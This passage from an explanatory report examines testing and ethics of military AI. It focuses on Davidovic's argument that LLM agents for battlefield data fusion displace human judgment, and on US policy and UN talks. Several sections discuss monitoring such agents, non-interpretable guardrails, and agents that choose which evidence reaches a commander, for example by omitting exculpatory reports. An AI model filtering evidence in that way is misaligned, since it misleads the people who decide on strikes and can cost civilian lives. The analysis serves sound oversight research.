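| Responsible | Operator certification, joint legal review | Who answers for inadequate tests |
| Equitable | Data from actual conditions, indirectly | Any specific test for unintended bias |
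| Traceable | Recorded decisions, explanations suited to each user | What an investigator needs afterward |
| Reliable | Lifecycle and modular testing, operating envelope, varied configurations, comparison with alternatives | Minimum standards |
| Governable | Graceful failure, gradual fielding | A required test of the off switch |

Reliability gets the most attention and equity the least, which is surprising because the audit framework Davidovic helped write lists bias first among its groups of metrics. The omission would be easy to fix. In the invented example, testers could count mistakes separately for buses, farm trucks and ambulances, in case most of the errors involve one type of vehicle.

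### Reassuring rivals

A security dilemma arises when one state arms itself, perhaps only for defense, and others feel less safe and arm in response. According to the political scientist Robert Jervis, its severity depends on whether attackers have the advantage and whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Regan and Davidovic think AI worsens the dilemma in both respects. Two weapons can look identical but have very different software, and that software changes so quickly that intelligence about it soon goes out of date. Machine speed also seems to favor whoever strikes first. These pressures give a frightened state a reason to skip testing.

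Regan and Davidovic advise states not to claim a decisive advantage or talk about an "AI arms race". They also recommend confidence-building measures like those of the Cold War. States could agree on definitions, exchange information about how to shut systems down safely, and let outsiders watch a system operate without seeing its code. An agreement on encounters between autonomous forces could follow the US-Soviet naval agreement on incidents at sea. States might also keep AI out of crucial nuclear functions. Regan and Davidovic admit that sharing safety methods could help a rival build better weapons, and they have no formula for weighing that risk.

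Davidovic and Regan treat the Pentagon's 2020 principles as a measure of this kind. The principles signal that the United States will field AI only after careful review. Because that review takes money and time, Davidovic and Regan call the commitment a "costly signal" that rivals won't lose out by being careful too.

But a costly signal is convincing only if it would be too expensive for a state that didn't mean it. Any state can publish principles cheaply. Testing is expensive, but rivals can't see most of it, and Regan and Davidovic suggest disclosing only the general process. Outside observers would make the signal more convincing, but they leave inspection for a later stage. Regan and Davidovic cite no rival that became more careful because of the American principles.

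Washington has since changed its message. The Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, wrote of an "AI arms race" in its AI strategy of January 9 and declared that "speed wins". It promised to eliminate "blockers" in several areas, including test and evaluation, and created a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. It also wants the latest AI models in use within 30 days of public release, which leaves little time for retesting. Defense One (2026) noted that the strategy does not mention the ethical use of AI. In a speech reported by Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Secretary Pete Hegseth redefined responsible AI as truthful AI that the department employs securely and lawfully, and said, "Gone are the days of equitable AI".

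The Department of Defense still has methods for careful testing. Its *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), issued four months before the strategy, covers continuous testing, adversarial testing and certification for particular tasks. But *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by a congressional watchdog in which officials said that AI weapons and projects didn't always closely follow the department's guidelines. The projects surveyed included weapons for target recognition.

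### When principles conflict

Some disputes would remain no matter how much the Pentagon tested. Suppose two versions of the desert model are available. One is more reliable because it makes fewer mistakes, while the other is more traceable because it gives reasons that an investigator can check after a strike. Tests can measure how many more mistakes the second version makes, but somebody has to decide whether its explanations justify them. Davidovic and Regan's method can reduce the problem, because joint tests may show that explanations help operators catch errors, but those tests won't measure the benefit to the investigator.

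Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2024), in *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence*, criticize the Pentagon's guidance for leaving such conflicts to practitioners who may lack the expertise to resolve them. They similarly criticize the Defense Innovation Unit's guidelines, which include the question of whether a team has clearly defined its tasks but no criteria for answering it.

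The same three researchers offer an alternative. Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas (2024), in *From AI Ethics Principles to Practices*, would give these decisions to an independent ethics board. Its members would include experts, defense officials, technology providers, and representatives of civil society and of organizations such as the ICRC. The board would work in three steps:

1. Divide the lifecycle into stages and identify who is accountable and what could go wrong at each. Too few stages would hide risks, and too many would make the guidance unwieldy.
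2. Interpret each principle by its purpose, as some courts interpret constitutions, and turn it into requirements for moving to the next stage. Before design begins, for example, a team might have to specify how a human can override the system.
3. Decide which principle prevails under which conditions, and how strictly a system must meet each requirement. The board would allow less leeway for a system that uses force against an enemy than for one that manages supplies.

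The board might choose the more accurate of the two desert models if operators use it only to decide where to look, and the explainable one if its label could lead to an attack. The board could also set the minimum standard that Davidovic and Regan's comparison lacks, but it would still need their tests to find out which systems meet that standard, and in which terrain.

The method depends on the board reaching agreement. Taddeo and colleagues follow the philosopher Jürgen Habermas in hoping that members will find rules whose effects all parties could accept as fair. This is a demanding standard for rules on targeting, especially since the civilians most at risk may live in another country and have only representatives on the board. The three researchers describe their sample requirements as purely hypothetical and leave the question of how to run the method in practice to later work. The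 UK Ministry of Defence funded the research, and Taddeo sits on the ministry's ethics advisory board.

The board could save time by setting default requirements for systems below a certain level of risk and examining only the riskier ones. It would still struggle to keep pace with a department that wants new models in service within 30 days.

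## Lifecycle risk management and the problem of AI agents, 2025–2026

The project that Davidovic and Greg Reichberg lead at PRIO runs from January 2025 to June 2028, with 11.5 million kroner (about $1.03 million) from the Research Council of Norway (Zaluska 2025). Its premise is that assessing the risks of an AI-enabled weapon requires following both the weapon's lifecycle and the process of choosing targets.

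Georgetown Law's Center on National Security, a partner in the project, describes these as two systems. The first ends when the weapon is available to the military, and its goal is a weapon that people can use ethically in the conditions they expect. The second ends when somebody uses the weapon, and its goal is ethical use. The distinction helps to locate a failure. The fault lies in the first system if an army orders a vehicle-recognition model for forests and nobody tests it in one, and in the second if the army buys the model for the desert and a commander uses it in a forest anyway.

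PRIO says its project *Ethical Risk Management for AI-Enabled Weapons* will map both processes, clarify terms, describe how militaries and the defense industry currently govern AI, and produce risk assessment tools for contractors, procurement teams, investors and users. The team also planned to interview weapons developers about how they make decisions. The project's publications by December 2026 include a taxonomy of human roles and a paper on AI agents, both by Davidovic. PRIO also lists her law journal article *Without a Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), on mitigating the ethical risks of AI-enabled and autonomous weapons. A procurement officer would probably find the risk assessment tools more useful, but PRIO describes them only in general terms.

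Davidovic's October 2025 taxonomy sorts human involvement by purpose, type and target, building on her 2023 work on purposes. The type is the kind of involvement a policy calls for, such as control, judgment, deliberation, or the preservation of a human's intent or values. The target is what the policy is meant to govern. Without these distinctions, proposals "risk remaining aspirational rather than actionable", according to PRIO (2025). For instance, two governments could both call for human judgment over a drone, but one might want an officer to be able to call it back, while the other might accept planning software that keeps to the commander's intent after the radio link fails.

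Wood and colleagues list a 2025 work by Davidovic among publications that use "AI" in a "diffuse and imprecise way". That criticism applies much less to her next paper, because it covers one kind of system doing a few specific jobs.

### Agents that combine battlefield data

Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues that some AI agents make human judgment ineffectual in the parts of the kill chain where they operate. The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. She is concerned with LLM agents that analyze intelligence, manage battles or combine reports from many sensors and sources into one picture of the battlefield (data fusion). An LLM agent combines a large language model with tools, memory and the ability to plan and act in repeated steps.

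Armies already use AI for data fusion because they collect far more data than people can read. Lattice, made by the defense company Anduril, connects drones, cameras and radars to a single display, filters out what seems unimportant, and can recommend sending another drone for a better look. Davidovic uses Lattice as an example of data fusion and notes that there is no public evidence that an LLM agent runs it.

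Conventional software for this job follows rules that its developers wrote or trained into it beforehand. It can raise an alert when something crosses a perimeter, but a commander can't tell it mid-mission to start looking for a hostage. An LLM agent could accept that instruction in plain language. Its language model would plan the steps, use databases and sensors, check the results, and repeat these steps until it reached the goal. In Davidovic's example, the agent finds that three cameras picked up a little blue matching the hostage's clothing and reports which truck probably holds the hostage.

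She attributes this usefulness to four features, and argues that each one also takes decisions away from people.

Initiative allows the agent to direct sensors and change methods without going back to the operator. For example, if tree shade once altered the apparent color of an enemy vehicle, the agent might accept a lower level of confidence when a similar vehicle appears under trees, or send a second sensor to check. A conventional system requests human input at thresholds its developers set, whereas the agent's language model determines when to request it. Davidovic adds that even if developers write an explicit rule about requesting input, the model will have to interpret it. That claim is too strong, because ordinary code can block an action until a person approves it, however the model interprets its instructions. She later recommends building components that work without the model's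 interpretation.

Because the agent can interpret information, it can work with raw material such as radio transcripts and operators' notes. Drone footage may show four vehicles while a patrol reports a "small convoy" and an intercepted fuel request implies a different number. The agent might treat the mismatch as significant in itself, a judgment an analyst would otherwise make. Language models can also give different answers to the same input, which makes it harder to reconstruct why the agent reached a conclusion and to hold anyone responsible for it.

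Goal-orientedness means that the agent breaks a commander's order into smaller tasks and determines what the order requires as circumstances change. If ordered to "maintain air superiority over sector 7", it might plan surveillance, threat identification and interception, then rearrange the plan when a new radar track appears.

Dynamic memory lets the agent use past observations and decisions in new inferences. The agent might raise the threat rating of a quiet area because a similar radar pattern once preceded an ambush. It may therefore respond differently to two situations that look identical to an observer, who can't easily tell whether the agent had better information or made a mistake. Dynamic memory also complicates the modular retesting that Davidovic and Regan proposed in 2023, because an agent's memory changes with every mission, even if nobody changes the software.

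Davidovic calls the combined effect a displacement of "normative and epistemic authority". Normative authority is the right and power to make choices that matter morally and legally. Epistemic authority, in her unusual sense, is the right and obligation to form the beliefs those choices depend on.

### A minimum test for human judgment

People disagree about what human judgment in the kill chain should look like, so Davidovic proposes a minimum that any version must meet. Human judgment must help explain and justify the particular outcome. She means explanation in the everyday sense, the factors people would mention first if asked why it happened.

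Davidovic argues that data fusion and intelligence analysis are often the main reasons why a strike hit one target and not another. If an LLM agent does that work, the initiative and interpretation behind it are no longer human. Human judgment is therefore missing from the explanation, and the system fails the test even if an officer approves every strike.

The paper gives a stronger and a weaker version of the test. In one passage, human judgment has to be a "key part" of the explanation, while in another it has to form "at least" a part. A commander who orders a search for a hostage is surely part of the explanation for what follows, since without the order nobody would have searched the trucks. Many LLM agents would therefore pass the weaker version. Davidovic needs the stronger one, under which a human setting the mission isn't enough, because the mission alone doesn't explain why the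 agent picked a particular truck.

### Three objections

Davidovic answers three objections to her argument. The most intuitive is that a human still makes the final decision. SIPRI similarly describes the risk from decision-support systems as indirect, because a false identification does harm only if a person acts on it.

Davidovic replies with an analogy. A police officer tells a prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene of a murder and that the suspect owns the same type of gun as the killer, but leaves out an alibi supported by video. The prosecutor charges the suspect in good faith, and months later the suspect turns out to be innocent. The wrongful charge happened mainly because of what the officer chose to pass on, even though the prosecutor signed the papers. The officer represents an AI agent that selects the evidence, and the prosecutor represents the human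 who approves the strike.

This is a good argument against treating the signature as proof of control, but the police officer in the analogy is a person. A commander who relies on human analysts is also in the prosecutor's position, and there human judgment does explain the outcome, because the analysts exercised it. The analogy therefore shows that the important decisions are made before the signature. To show that no human made them, Davidovic also has to rule out that the people who built and tested the agent did.

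Another objection is that judgment by the people who develop and test an agent may be enough, since governments increasingly accept that humans can exercise judgment before deployment. Davidovic agrees that a person need not decide at every step. But she replies that an agent's changing sub-goals and memory put too much distance between the developers' intentions and any particular strike, and that the commander's intentions don't close the gap. A commander's settings on Aegis, the ship defense system she discussed in 2022, help explain why it fires, whereas an instruction to find a hostage explains much less of what an agent does. She admits that what counts as "too far away" is one of the most important questions in the debate, and she doesn't provide a measure.

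The remaining objection is that people could monitor the agent as it works. Davidovic takes this seriously because real oversight would satisfy at least some of those who want human judgment, but she doubts that it is possible. The agent processes too much for a person to follow, so another AI system would have to do the monitoring, and that system would also have to interpret what it found. The people overseeing that system would be judging whether the software works properly, which is a different task from judging whether a truck is a legitimate target.

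Her reply is persuasive about watching everything in real time but less so about checking afterward, which she also finds hard to imagine without another agent. Reviewers can find a pattern without following every decision. They could draw 200 reports at random from those the agent discarded and count how many mentioned civilians. This would come too late for anyone the agent had already helped to kill, but it could reveal that the agent regularly omits the equivalent of the alibi.

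### What the conclusion depends on

Davidovic concludes that militaries can't justifiably use these agents for data fusion and battle management in lethal settings, now or in the foreseeable future. This conclusion holds only if ethical use requires "context-appropriate human judgment and control", a condition she supports mainly by pointing out how widely policymakers and scholars accept it.

The agreement covers less than Davidovic's argument needs. She takes the phrase from a draft text that states have been negotiating in Geneva, and the sentence she quotes from the December 2025 version concerns lethal autonomous weapons. An AI agent that prepares information for an officer who then fires isn't obviously such a weapon. The 2025 report of the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain supports her better. It covers the entire lifecycle of military AI and warns of an erosion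 of human judgment in decisions about force, but its guidance does not bind states.

The law may not supply the condition either. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) quotes Tim McFarland of the University of Queensland, who finds no rules of humanitarian law that "necessarily preclude a degree of reliance on machines". This doesn't refute Davidovic, since a degree of reliance is compatible with strict limits, but it means she needs a moral argument as well as a legal one. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) goes further and calls much of the ethical anxiety about military AI misplaced, because artillery, bombing and precision weapons had already put distance between those who use force and those who suffer it. That history doesn't address Davidovic's worry about who selects the evidence, because a weapon with a longer range adds physical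 distance without selecting evidence.

Her 2023 work on the purposes of control raises a harder problem, because it implies that the safety case for involving a human depends on evidence. If tests showed that an agent misidentified fewer civilians than human analysts did, safety would favor using it, even though the agent failed the test of explanation. The 2026 paper nevertheless says that human presence becomes ineffectual "for almost any purpose". The argument is stronger for responsibility and dignity, where it matters that a person made the decision.

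The paper offers no evidence from a fielded LLM agent of this kind. Davidovic acknowledges that it is unclear how far such uses have progressed, but she gives reasons to expect them. Banks, for example, already combine transaction records, location data and credit reports to detect fraud. The Pentagon has announced plans for agents, and its Defense Innovation Unit offered a $100 million prize in January 2026 for software that lets people command autonomous vehicles in plain language. She also cites the American military's use of language models in the 2026 war on Iran. These facts make such agents likely, but they don't show how often one would omit something important or whether operators would notice. Davidovic makes a stronger claim in her summary for BABL AI (2026), which opens by stating that militaries around the world "are deploying" LLM agents for data fusion.

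### A ban and four recommendations

According to Werner (2026), in *BABL AI Chief Ethics Officer Jovana Davidovic Addresses Agentic AI Risks*, Davidovic discussed possible restrictions or prohibitions on some kinds of AI for warfare at a summit on responsible military AI in Spain in February 2026. By April she had set aside a ban on LLM agents for data fusion and battle management as unrealistic, because companies and armies were already building, testing or selling them. In her summary, she calls a ban the "logical implication" of her argument but warns that it could become a fiction without credible enforcement. The paper itself leaves open whether a ban would be right in an ideal world.

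An international ban is unlikely, but that doesn't make the agents acceptable. A single defense ministry could decline to buy them for targeting without waiting for a treaty, though it might fear being slower than an enemy that had them.

Davidovic makes four recommendations for a world in which militaries use the agents anyway:

1. Stop treating human judgment as the central safeguard, especially in parts of the kill chain where it can't be effective.
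2. Develop new ways to test the agents, including attempts to make them fail, trials in real conditions, and tests of people and agents working together.
3. Require technical oversight, such as guardrails and parts of the controlling software that a language model does not interpret.
4. Set limits on how far human judgment may be from the outcome, depending on what the judgment is for and on how people ordinarily explain and attribute outcomes.

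The third is the easiest to turn into a contract requirement. For example, a buyer could insist that ordinary code send the operator every sensor report of a person near a proposed target, even those the agent classified as irrelevant. The operator would then at least receive evidence that might count against the proposal. But the operator might get hundreds of reports and stop reading them, and some other program would have to recognize a person before any report could be sent. Testers would need to find out whether operators made better decisions with the extra reports.

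The first recommendation is in tension with the main argument. Davidovic condemns the agents because they can't meet the requirement of human judgment, and then advises policymakers to rely on that requirement less. A government could accept everything she says about the agents and conclude that it should abandon the requirement rather than the agents. To prevent this, she would have to show which of the requirement's purposes nothing else can serve. The fourth recommendation starts to do this by making the permitted distance depend on the purpose, but it doesn't set any limits.

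### American policy and the UN talks

The Department of War's AI strategy of January 2026 encourages the uses that worry Davidovic. One of its seven leading projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The strategy calls for a first demonstration within six months and tells the department to treat moving too slowly as a bigger danger than "imperfect alignment".

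The department will judge its AI projects and decide future funding largely by how much people use the projects and how they affect missions. Heavy use could mean that an agent works well, or that officers trust it too much. A program office would need another measure, such as how often operators catch the agent's mistakes, to tell the difference. The strategy also ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services within 180 days. A company that sells the department a language model would then find it harder to forbid the model's use in targeting.

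The strategy doesn't mention the five principles of 2020 or the directive on autonomous weapons, but it orders the CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the new priorities. Both are department policy rather than statute, so they have little protection from the strategy's waiver board. Even if the directive applies in full, it excludes systems that aren't weapons, so it may not cover an agent that only combines data. Tan (2026) argued in July, in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, that the department's definitions need an update.

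The department has meanwhile been reorganizing for more autonomy. On September 30, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together and improve military drone operations (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

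International rules are unlikely to fill the gap soon. At talks in Geneva in November 2026, the 128 member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban on autonomous weapons, Ziegler (2026) reported in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. Russia blocked formal negotiations, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, and CNA (2026) reported that American opposition also helped weaken the agreement. During the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of binding rules in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

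Diplomats have also begun to discuss AI that informs decisions but does not fire weapons. SIPRI traces this shift to 2023 and notes that reported uses of AI in Gaza and Ukraine drew particular attention to decision-support systems. The UN General Assembly agreed to hold informal exchanges in 2026 on military AI and its consequences for peace and security. A data fusion agent is a more natural topic for those exchanges than for the Geneva talks, but informal exchanges are far from a binding rule for buyers.
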